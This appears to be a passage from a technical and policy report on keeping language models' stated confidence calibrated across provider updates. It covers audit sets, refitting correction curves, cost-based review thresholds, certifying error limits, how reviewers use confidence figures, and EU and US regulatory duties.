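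Repeated testing raises the risk of a false alarm. An overseer who runs a fresh 5% test every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the model never changes. With weekly tests, the chance is 93%. Dividing the 5% among twelve monthly tests keeps the yearly risk below 5%, but raises the sample needed for the first row from 113 to about 193 answers. Alternatively, an overseer can use a betting test, like the one Dey and colleagues proposed for adopting a curve, and check the stake after every answer without raising the risk of a false alarm.

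### Building an audit set

An audit set is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, recommend rerunning one every quarter and whenever the provider, version, precision or sampling settings change. They advise comparing calibration before and after, and pausing the work or returning to the old version if calibration has got worse.

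The questions have to resemble the real work. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Gemma model was clearly stricter than the old one on 48 test proposals, half of them chosen for being obviously sound or obviously flawed. On 220 ordinary proposals, the difference was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

Audits also have to use the same settings as the requests they cover. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on increasingly harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked normal until 90% of the training data was harmful, but with reasoning off they got steadily worse. An audit with reasoning on might similarly miss a fall in accuracy that affects only requests without it.

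A fixed set of questions also becomes less reliable over time. Each time the overseer sends the questions to a provider, they may enter a later model's training data, and published questions almost certainly will. The new model then does well on the audit but no better on real work. Guo found signs of such memory. Given only the titles of conference papers that already had decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 named a first author 27 times and was right every time. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognized, when about 5 acceptances would have been expected.

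To guard against contamination, an overseer can keep the test set private and replace part of it regularly. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update on a permanent set and on a fresh one. If the new version improves only on the permanent set, the overseer should suspect contamination. To make this comparison, the overseer also has to run the fresh questions on the old version before the provider withdraws it.

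Abbas and colleagues also suggest tracking how often an update changes what the system does with a request, such as answering it or sending it to a person:

$$D = \Pr\bigl[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr]$$

Here g(x) is the action taken on request x. This measure needs no labels, but as they point out, it cannot detect a change in the content of the answers. In the example, every answer skips review both before and after the update, so D is zero even though the number of errors rises by two thirds.

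### Pinning, refitting and full review

Pinning, which means choosing a dated snapshot instead of an alias, is the easiest protection and usually worth doing. It stops the provider from moving the overseer to a new model without warning, and the lack of detected changes on OpenAI's endpoints suggests that it often works. It doesn't keep the system prompt or the serving software constant. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) treats changes in how a provider delivers a model as a separate problem from replacing the model, and notes that in both cases an old audit result contains no sign that it has expired. Running an open model on one's own machines gives control over all of this, but requires maintaining the machines.

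Pinned snapshots also expire. Four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested in 2023 were already due for withdrawal the following year. Pinning a snapshot therefore postpones refitting the correction and lets the overseer choose when to do it, while both versions are still available.

Refitting works well if the update mainly raised or lowered the scores overall. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold for 33% of proposals. An isotonic curve fitted on the test proposals cut this to 19%. For Gemma, every curve they tried did worse than no correction, because the update had moved the scores of weak and strong proposals in opposite directions. They suggest that, before fitting anything, overseers check first whether the scores still distinguish good work from bad, and then whether the proposals' ranking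 has changed. Their check takes about 200 calls to the models.

A refit should give old labels less weight than new ones. Suppose the overseer in the example has 200 old answers, 170 of them right, and adds 100 new ones, 75 of them right. The combined rate is 82%, which is still above the review threshold of 80%, although the model is now right only 75% of the time.

A fixed timetable for refitting a correction is hard to justify from the little evidence available. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) studied models that predict clicks on advertisements and found that their calibration error did not grow steadily with time since training. Refitting on recent data usually helped when a model was badly calibrated, but sometimes made it worse. Language models may behave differently, but providers change them at irregular times, so it makes sense to schedule regular checks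 and refit when a check shows a problem.

The work depends on how many tasks need human marking. At five minutes per answer, marking the 113 answers in the example takes a little over nine hours, which is manageable after every update. Refitting curves for twenty kinds of task, with 200 answers each, takes about 333 hours, or eight weeks for one person. According to Guo, Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, roughly one every seven weeks. One person could not refit all twenty curves for every release, so the overseer would have to skip releases, hire more markers or use tasks that a program can check.

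Until new labels are ready, the safest option is to return to reviewing every answer. This takes a lot of work, but each reviewed answer is also a label, so a service with 1,000 answers a day could collect enough to refit the correction on the first day. Sheng and Lu suggest a less demanding alternative, sending only the riskiest requests back to the old model. They present it as a proof of concept, and it works only while the old model is available.

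An overseer who never reviews high-confidence answers gets no labels for them, and so cannot notice when they become less accurate. Checking a random 2% of accepted answers would fix this. At 1,000 accepted answers a day, that gives 20 labels a day, or 113 in about six days. By then, the model in the example would have made nearly 600 more errors than the overseer had planned for.

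## How should an overseer act on a corrected number?

An overseer should accept an answer when the expected harm from an error is too small to justify the effort of checking, and send it to review otherwise. This rule requires a calibrated probability. An overseer who has to keep errors below a fixed limit also needs a statistical bound on the error rate among accepted answers, and a few hundred graded answers are often too few to establish one. Human reviewers seem to decide better with an accurate confidence figure than with a distorted one, but the studies below did not test this with a language model's corrected stated confidence.

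### When a check is worth its cost

Let q be the corrected probability that an answer is right, L the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and c the cost of a review. Accepting the answer costs (1 − q)L on average. If review catches every error, it costs c, so accepting is cheaper when

$$(1-q)\,L < c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

If an error is 10 times as bad as a review, an overseer can skip the review when the corrected confidence is above 90%. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) treats a misrouted support ticket as 5 times as bad as a manual check, which puts the threshold at 80%.

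Model B from the earlier example states 90% on all 200 of its answers and gets 62% of them right. An overseer who trusts the raw number would expect 20 errors, costing 200, the same as reviewing every answer, and could just as well skip review. But there are actually 76 errors, which cost 760. An overseer who corrects 90% to 62% would review every answer and save 560 compared with skipping review.

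Underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. If a model states 80% but is right 95% of the time, the overseer loses 1 on each review to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. With these values, an unnecessary review wastes at most 1, while wrongly skipping one can add up to 9 to the loss. Small errors in the correction matter little near the threshold for review. Accepting an answer that is actually 88% likely to be right adds only 0.2 to the expected loss compared with reviewing it.

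Real reviewers miss errors and sometimes introduce new ones. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for this with r_H, the share of answers that are still wrong after review. Review then pays only if

$$q < 1 - r_H - \frac{c}{L}$$

If 5% of reviewed answers are still wrong, the threshold in the example falls from 90% to 85%. If the right-hand side is zero or less, review is never worthwhile, however unreliable the model is.

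The bar for accepting an answer without review also depends on how much harm an error would do. If an error is twice as bad as having to do a review, the bar is 50%, and if it is 100 times as bad, the bar is 99%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes the same point about classifiers: when one wrong label does more harm than another, no single threshold can be right for both. With a corrected probability, the overseer can move the bar for each request without refitting anything.

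### Several models in one review queue

Most overseers can't review every answer that falls below the bar. If reviewers have time for only k answers, they save the most on average by reviewing in descending order of expected saving, (1 − q)L − c, and stopping after k answers or when the saving reaches zero, whichever comes first.

Within one model, and with equal costs, a rising correction curve leaves this order unchanged. Across models, separate curves can reverse it. Suppose Model B shares a queue with Model D, which states 80% on every answer and is right 88% of the time:

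| Model | Stated | Right | Expected saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90% | 62% | 2.8 |
| D | 80% | 88% | 0.2 |

Models B and D each give 100 answers, and reviewers can check only 100 of the 200. Sorting by raw confidence puts Model D's answers first, so reviewers fix 12 errors and leave 38, for a loss of 380. Sorting by corrected confidence puts Model B's answers first, so reviewers fix 38 errors and leave 12, for a loss of 120. Correcting both models with a single rising curve would keep the raw order and therefore the extra loss of 260.

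Khan and Misri's tests on Laya, the small model that chooses among supplied options, show a similar effect between groups of questions. Khan and Misri wanted Laya to answer as many items as possible with an error rate of about 10%:

| Method | Items answered | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original probabilities | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One threshold, separately corrected probabilities | 46.3% | 10.5% |
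| A separate threshold per group, original probabilities | 45.4% | 10.3% |

Almost all of the gain came from treating the groups separately, and correcting the probabilities added little. An overseer with a fixed error limit and no shared review queue could therefore set one threshold on raw confidence for each model and task. The overseer needs correction curves when answers from different models share a review queue, or when the seriousness of an error varies from one request to the next.

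Corrected confidence can also help decide which model should answer. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) used the difference in confidence between a small and a large model to choose between them. On all five language data sets, calibrated confidence gave higher accuracy than uncalibrated confidence when the small model did the same share of the work.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used a chain of three models, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4, to compare pairs of summaries. Each model either chose the better summary or passed the pair on, and the aim was to agree with human raters at least 90% of the time. With an uncorrected threshold of 0.9 for all three models, the system met this target in none of 1,000 random splits of the data. With a threshold fitted to each model, it met the target in 90.8% of the splits, but judged 56% of the pairs instead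 of 65%.

The fitted thresholds also included a safety margin for chance, which explains part of the improvement. When Jung and colleagues used GPT-4 alone and picked the lowest threshold that met the target on 500 labelled examples, that threshold met the target on new examples in only 47.5% of the splits. The models are old, but a threshold that only just meets the target on a sample will miss it on new work about half the time, whether the confidence scores come from token probabilities, as they did here, or from the model's stated confidence.

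### Certifying an error limit

Shen uses an exact binomial test to provide such a margin. The overseer chooses a limit on the error rate and a threshold, then counts the marked answers that the threshold accepts, n, and the errors among them, k. The test finds the highest true error rate u that is still reasonably compatible with so few errors:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

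The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate is u. At any higher rate, k or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The overseer can certify the threshold if u is no higher than the limit. If a threshold's true error rate exceeds the limit, the overseer will certify it at most 5% of the time.

With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − u)^n = 0.05. The bound is then 10.1% for 28 accepted answers and 9.8% for 29, so the overseer needs 29 to certify a limit of 10%. One error in the sample raises that requirement to 46 accepted answers, and two errors raise it to 61. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports bounds of this kind for a small Gemma model, with 7% for no failures in 41 cases and 13% for none in 22.

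These counts assume that the overseer chose the threshold before seeing the results. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes a lucky pass more likely, so Shen divides the 5% by the number of different confidence values in the sample, each of which is a possible threshold. With 20 values, each test may fail only 0.25% of the time, and the overseer needs 57 error-free answers instead of 29.

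Jung and colleagues avoid this penalty by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from the strictest down, and stopping at the first failure. Every test can then use the full 5%. But if the first threshold is very strict, it may accept too few answers to pass, which ends the search at once.

Shen applied the certificate to the 22 model-task pairs, with 200 marked questions for each. At a limit of 20%, only three pairs passed:

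| Certified pair | Test answers accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B on ARC | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on ARC | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

At a limit of 10%, no pair passed. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, the certified policy accepted answers with a corrected confidence of at least 70.2%. The model answered a legal question about domestic violence incorrectly, with a stated confidence of 90%. Correction lowered this to 69.6%, so the policy sent the question to a person.

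A refusal does not show that a model exceeds the limit. Qwen2.5-14B got about 8% of the ARC questions wrong, but Shen's method refused it at a 10% limit. If there are 20 possible thresholds and one accepts all 200 marked answers, the test allows at most 8 errors at that threshold, while an error rate of 8% produces about 16. Gemma3-12B did slightly better on ARC than Qwen2.5-7B, yet the method refused it at a 20% limit. Under the same assumptions, the test would allow 24 errors, and Gemma's error rate implies about 22, so a slightly unlucky sample could explain the refusal.

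Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many accepted, marked answers give an 80% chance of certifying a limit of 10%:

| True error rate | Groups certified together | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 179 |
| 5% | 50 | 450 |
| 9% | 50 | 13,407 |

Certifying many model-task pairs at once moderately raises the number of marked answers needed for each pair. An error rate close to the limit raises it enormously, so an overseer in that position would usually do better to find a stronger model or accept a looser limit than to mark more answers.

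After a refusal, the safe course is to review everything. If the observed error rate is well below the limit, the reviews may soon supply enough labels for a new test. If it is above the limit at every threshold, as it probably was for Llama3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, more labels are unlikely to help. Shen argues that refusing is useful because a system that always returns a threshold may give autonomy to a model that should not have it.

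A certificate covers the average error rate of the accepted answers, but the cost rule depends on how likely each answer is to be wrong. Suppose a threshold accepts 100 answers with a 4% error rate and 40 with a 25% error rate. The average is 10%, so with enough data the threshold would pass at a limit of 20%. But accepting an answer from the second group has an expected cost of 2.5, while reviewing it costs 1. The overseer should use the cost rule to decide which answers to accept, and the certificate to check that their average error rate stays within the limit. The certificate also depends on future questions resembling the marked ones, and Shen's thresholds failed when moved to another task.

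### What to show a human reviewer

So far, the number has determined which answers reach a reviewer. If the reviewer also sees the number, its benefit depends on how people use it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, come closest to comparing a corrected number with an uncorrected one. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Everyone received advice of the same quality, but the average confidence shown was 60%, 70% or 80%.

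People improved by 11.9 percentage points with the accurate confidence figure, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Fewer than 30% of those who saw a distorted figure noticed the distortion. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave feedback after each practice task. About three quarters then recognized the distortion. They followed bad advice from the overconfident AI less often, but they also rejected good advice more often, and their results did not improve significantly. An overseer should therefore correct the number before showing it, rather than show the wrong number with a warning.

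*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared other ways to describe an AI's reliability. In the experiment, 272 people in five groups judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI, a conventional classifier rather than a language model, was right on 80% of the cases.

| What people saw | Share of right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
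| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and the difference between those two could easily be due to chance. The record on similar cases was a kind of corrected number, because a program grouped similar individuals and showed how often the AI had been right about them.

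Both figures also misled people on some of the AI's errors. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that four of the AI's eight errors came with high confidence and a good record. On those four, the odds that people followed the AI were 2.8 times as high when they saw its confidence as when they saw only its answer, and 1.9 times as high when they saw its record. On the other four, both figures made people less likely to follow it.

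*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) gives advice to doctors based on a study with the same number of participants and the same five-way design. Its abstract reports that showing the AI's overall accuracy did not help, but showing its record on similar cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results match this except for the claim about confident errors, which is doubtful because the record made people more likely to follow the AI in those cases than seeing the answer alone did. The abstract also leaves out that ordinary confidence scores did at least as well as the record. An overseer could reasonably use either the record on similar cases or the confidence score, but not overall accuracy alone.

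### Explanations and stated probabilities

A model can explain its answer as well as state its confidence in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with university students. In the first, 27 people solved visual pattern puzzles. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their own confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

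The second experiment gave such puzzles to 100 people in five groups of 20, and the AI was wrong on four of every ten. People who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of its errors, while those who saw probabilities from a specialized image model corrected 37.5% of that model's errors. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper was originally called "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. The revision of August 2026 dropped that title and reports that the differences in error correction were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with AI help either. The experiment doesn't establish an effect, but it could easily have missed a real one, because it had only 20 people per group and no advance calculation of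 the sample size needed.

The third experiment is the most relevant to stated confidence. Eighty people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which answered 60% of them correctly. One group saw the uncorrected probabilities that ChatGPT-5 stated for each option.

| What people saw | Right AI answers kept | Wrong AI answers corrected | Final accuracy |
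|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and stated probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanation was clearly the most useful here. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for error correction and accuracy, so one is probably a copying mistake, but it is hard to explain a gap of at least 17 points over every other group that way. They note that ChatGPT-5 often stated very high probabilities for wrong answers. The result is therefore evidence against showing reviewers raw stated confidence, but it doesn't show how a corrected figure would have done.

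In three of the four groups, people did worse than the AI's own 60%. With stated probabilities, 53% of the answers were wrong after review, so r_H is 0.53 and the cost rule's bar for accepting an answer falls to 1 − 0.53 − 0.10, or 37%. The model was right 60% of the time, so accepting all of its answers would have been better than this kind of review. With the model's explanations, r_H was 0.275 and the bar was 62.5%, so review would have been slightly better than accepting them all. The questions were hard for students, and expert reviewers should do better, but an overseer can't assume that review improves answers.

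### What reviewers can add

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge from a model's writing alone whether its answers are right. Across their experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

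Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". When the wording matched the model's token probability, participants' estimates became better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones more accurately. But on the multiple-choice questions, participants' final answers did not improve. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. When participants changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Reviewers can use a good confidence figure to decide which answers to doubt, but they still need some way to find the right one.

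This also affects which answers reviewers should check first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking answers by the chance of an error, the harm it would do, the cost of review and whether a reviewer could fix it. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers in its test data, users saw nearly the same number of wrong answers under this ranking as under one based on risk alone. Ranking by review value left less risk unresolved, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

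Even a perfectly calibrated number can be less useful when it fits poorly with a reviewer's own judgement. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the whole pile, and then saw the AI's calibrated probability that it was red. In one group, the researchers chose the visible cards so that players tended to be less confident in red when red was more likely than the AI's figure. Among players whose first guess was wrong, those in this group ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points less often than those in groups without this conflict.

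Correcting the AI's number again, separately for different levels of the player's own confidence, recovered only about two points. To do the same, an overseer would have to record each reviewer's judgement before showing them the model's number. The overseer could also use those records to measure how often reviewers fix the model's errors and how often they replace its right answers with wrong ones. Both rates are needed to estimate r_H.

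## Who is responsible for keeping the correction valid?

In practice, the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the model and acts on its answers, has to keep the correction valid. None of the EU and US rules described below expressly requires anyone to keep a language model's stated confidence calibrated, and they rarely require the provider to tell deployers when the model's behaviour has changed. A better arrangement would leave measurement to whoever has the task and the labels, and have the provider announce changes and keep the old version available until others have tested the new one.

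### What each side knows

| What a valid correction depends on | Model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| When the weights, system prompt or serving software changed | Knows | Has to infer it from the output |
| How the model was trained | Knows | Knows what the provider discloses |
| Which questions come in, and in what mix | Knows little | Knows |
| Which answers were right | Seldom learns | Learns by marking them |
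| What an error costs | Doesn't know | Knows |

A provider could measure calibration before every release, but only on its own questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration gap ranged from 1 to 16 points across three tasks, so a provider's figure can't replace a measurement on the deployer's task.

The deployer can make that measurement but may not know when to repeat it. In the earlier example of an unannounced update, random checks took about six days to detect the fall in accuracy. If the provider had announced the update, the deployer could have returned to full review on the first day.

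Deployers also invalidate corrections themselves. Abbas and colleagues note that when computing capacity runs low, a system may shorten the text it gives the model, retrieve fewer documents or switch off a checking step. Camuffo and colleagues found that choices such as prompt wording and model selection could shift text-labelling results by 12 to 85 percentage points. A provider has no reason to report such changes, because the model has not changed.

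Often a third company, a vendor, builds a product such as a hiring tool on somebody else's model and sells it to deployers. The vendor chooses the prompt and the model version, and may be able to collect marked answers from many customers. It is therefore often better placed to maintain a correction than the model's developer or the deployer.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, on the vendor, which it calls the provider. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an explainer on euaiact.com, the delays are 16 and 12 months, and the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

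The European Commission's *Article 15* page gives the Act's main rule on performance, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it. The article does not mention calibration or confidence.

This omission matters even when a vendor meets the accuracy rule. In an earlier example, an update raised stated confidence from 90% to 95% while accuracy stayed at 85%. The declared accuracy would still be correct, but the old curve would return 92% instead of 85%. An overseer who reviews only answers below 90% would go from checking every answer to checking none, and would miss 150 errors per 1,000 answers.

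A vendor could also choose to declare a calibration measure. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page, part of the Act's preamble, refers more broadly to "performance metrics", and aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy. The stronger legal argument probably rests on Article 14, which requires vendors to design systems so that the people overseeing them can correctly interpret the output. Users can hardly do that if a product displays "90%" on answers that are right 62% of the time. This is an interpretation of Article 14, which does not set a calibration standard.

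The Act also requires vendors to collect and analyse performance data after release. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it according to the vendor's instructions and report risks. This monitoring could reveal a fall in accuracy, but a vendor who monitors only accuracy would miss the change in the example above.

An update to the underlying model can trigger a new conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. This happens if the update is a "substantial modification", a change that the vendor did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition does not depend on who made the change, so an update by the model provider could qualify. But the vendor first has to find out about the update and judge its effect.

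Under the European Union's amended text, the high-risk rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of design changes. The text doesn't make clear whether putting a new model behind an unchanged product counts as a significant design change, and a vendor that wants to stay outside the rules has a reason to argue that it doesn't. The Commission must issue guidelines on several of these articles and could answer the question in them.

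Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, have had separate duties to keep technical documentation up to date and to share some of it with companies that build on their models. The documentation covers details such as the model's architecture, size and training data, but it doesn't have to include calibration. The duty to update it is also much weaker than a duty to warn customers before the model's behaviour changes.

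A contract could fill this gap. Article 25(4) requires the vendor of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. The July amendment allows fines for breaches of this article. Once the article applies, a vendor could use it to demand notice of model updates, though the Act does not state that such notice is always necessary.

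### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get certain updates authorised in advance. Under its guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, explains how it will test and introduce each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

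This suits a correction curve well, because a manufacturer could plan to refit the curve whenever it adopts a new model version and set a maximum calibration error that the refitted curve must meet on fresh cases. The guidance largely leaves the choice of measures to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer has to meet a calibration limit only if its plan includes one.

The plan binds the device manufacturer but not the company that supplies the language model. If a device used an alias, an update could reach patients before the manufacturer had run the promised tests. To follow the plan, the manufacturer would need a pinned snapshot or its own copy of the model. Any change outside the plan might need a new application.

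### Banks in the United States

US bank regulators come closest to describing the work of maintaining a correction, but their main guidance excludes language models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies to replace guidance from 2011, recommends comparing a model's output with outcomes and considering recalibration when the two keep diverging. For a model that outputs probabilities, that comparison amounts to a calibration check. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can act by itself, because the agencies consider both new and quickly changing.

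The correction curve could fall within the guidance even though the language model does not, because the curve uses statistics to turn data into a numerical estimate. A Platt curve with two constants may be too simple to count, since the definition refers to a "complex" method. If it does count, the guidance would advise a bank to validate the curve but would not cover the language model that supplies the curve's only input.

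The Federal Reserve advises banks that buy models from vendors to keep monitoring the results and to expect that they may not receive the code or data. It recommends basing how often they validate a model on how often and how extensively it changes, which a bank cannot do if the vendor doesn't announce changes. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it.

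The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when it gave its examiners a framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" (OCC, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess each use before deployment and after a material change, and may adapt its checks to models that a third party updates continuously. The framework lets the bank choose its metrics and creates no enforceable requirements.

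The bank remains responsible even when someone else holds the information. In September the banking agencies proposed new guidance on outside suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The proposal is not final, and Newsroom America's *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies extended the comment deadline to 16 December.

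### What model providers publish

Providers announce model retirements more reliably than model changes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish retirement dates for their models, and in 2025 Anthropic's policy promised at least 60 days' notice, or about eight and a half weeks, before it retired a publicly released model. In the earlier calculation, one person took about eight weeks to refit twenty curves by hand, so a deployer would have to start almost immediately.

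A deployer who uses a dated snapshot gets the same model until it is retired, but the serving software can still change. If the deployer uses an alias, both the model and the software can change.

Published calibration figures are rarer still. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none for the recent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models they checked. The companies seem able to produce them. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included a calibration chart, though for token probabilities, and its 2024 SimpleQA study compared several models' stated confidence with their accuracy on short factual questions.

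### Which duties would help

The most direct remedy would be a duty to announce every change in behaviour, but none of the rules above contains one. Taken literally, such a duty would produce too many notices. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 configuration fingerprints for one snapshot in about three months. If each had led to a notice and a check of 113 answers, the deployer would have marked 14,577 answers, probably for changes that mostly made no difference. The large shifts in output that Chauvin and colleagues looked for came only about once every 14 months per endpoint.

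A workable duty would therefore need a threshold. The provider could run a fixed set of questions before each change and notify customers if accuracy or mean stated confidence moved by more than, say, two percentage points. By the formula used earlier for audit sets, detecting a fall in accuracy from 85% to 83% takes about 2,600 questions per type of task. That is little work for a provider if a program can mark the answers. Providers who worry that advance notice of a security fix would help attackers could announce the fix when it takes effect, without giving details.

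Providers could also publish calibration for each version and type of task with little effort. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue for treating calibration as a main criterion in evaluating models, and this breakdown would extend their proposal. It would give deployers a better first guess at the correction than a model's family or size. In the earlier calculation, a borrowed correction that was five points off was worth about as much as 75 marked answers. Deployers might mistake the first guess for a finished correction. To limit this risk, a provider should publish the whole curve, since a single ECE doesn't show whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. It should also publish the prompt, the number of answers and the share of questions the model declined.

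Long-lived snapshots would reduce how often deployers have to refit. No regulator mentioned here requires them, and they are expensive because every old version in service occupies hardware that a newer one could use. Staying with an old version to preserve its correction can also mean more wrong answers. If the old version is right 85% of the time and the new one 92%, the old one makes 70 more errors per 1,000 answers. Deployers mainly need time to run both versions side by side. An overlap of three months would let one person refit the twenty curves with about a month to spare.

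Disclosure of lineage already has some official support. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a documentation form with an entry for any earlier model that the provider modified or fine-tuned. Disclosure would help only modestly with correcting stated confidence, because even a closely related parent is only a rough guide. It would be more useful as a warning. If two of a deployer's products share a parent and one starts to fail, the deployer should check the other. Providers may regard training details as trade secrets, but naming the parent model reveals much less than describing the training.

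Revalidation before reuse is the duty with the most direct benefit because it measures the model on the deployer's own task. For models covered by its guidance, the Federal Reserve recommends that banks consider additional analysis when they extend a model beyond its original use. Abbas and colleagues propose also reporting how a deployment's behaviour changes across updates, along with its error rates and the load on human reviewers. The main objection is the cost of marking answers, which is hardest for small organisations to meet.

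### Would published scores become training targets?

If customers compared models by a published calibration score, developers would train for it. An overall ECE is especially easy to improve without helping anyone. A model that is right on 80% of the test questions can reach an ECE of zero by stating 80% every time. If it still states 80% on a deployer's task where it is right half the time, it is 30 points overconfident. The calibration reward that Wang and colleagues tested on Qwen3-8B had a similar effect.

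Adding the Brier score and AUROC would expose this trick. A developer could still train on questions like those in the test, though Yax and colleagues' results suggest that the improvement might not fully carry over to other topics. Declining difficult questions could also raise a score, which is another reason to publish the share of questions left unanswered.

The objection is therefore stronger against a single number from a public test than against several measures from private questions that an independent tester regularly replaces. Training for the latter kind of test might even make stated confidence more useful. Local checks would still be necessary, because no public score can cover every deployer's task.

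### Would labelling duties favour large deployers?

The number of checked answers needed to fit a correction curve does not depend on how much an organisation uses the model. Suppose a provider releases a new version every seven weeks, as Anthropic did with Opus in 2026, and a deployer refits one curve with 200 checked answers each time. That makes about 1,400 checked answers a year, which is 1.4% of the total for a company that handles 100,000 answers a year but 70% for one that handles 2,000. The smaller company could review every answer with only 600 more checks.

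Exempting small organisations would solve the cost problem but not the risk, because a wrongly rejected loan applicant is harmed just as much when the bank is small. The Federal Reserve generally leaves banks with $30 billion or less in assets out of its guidance, on the ground that their own practices usually suit their size and risk.

A vendor can instead spread the marking across its customers. If 50 customers with 2,000 answers a year use the same product, model version and prompt, the 1,400 marked answers come to 28 per customer. This works only if the customers' questions are similar, so the vendor should compare error rates across customers. Otherwise, errors that cancel could go unnoticed in the pooled labels, as they did in Khan and Misri's tests.
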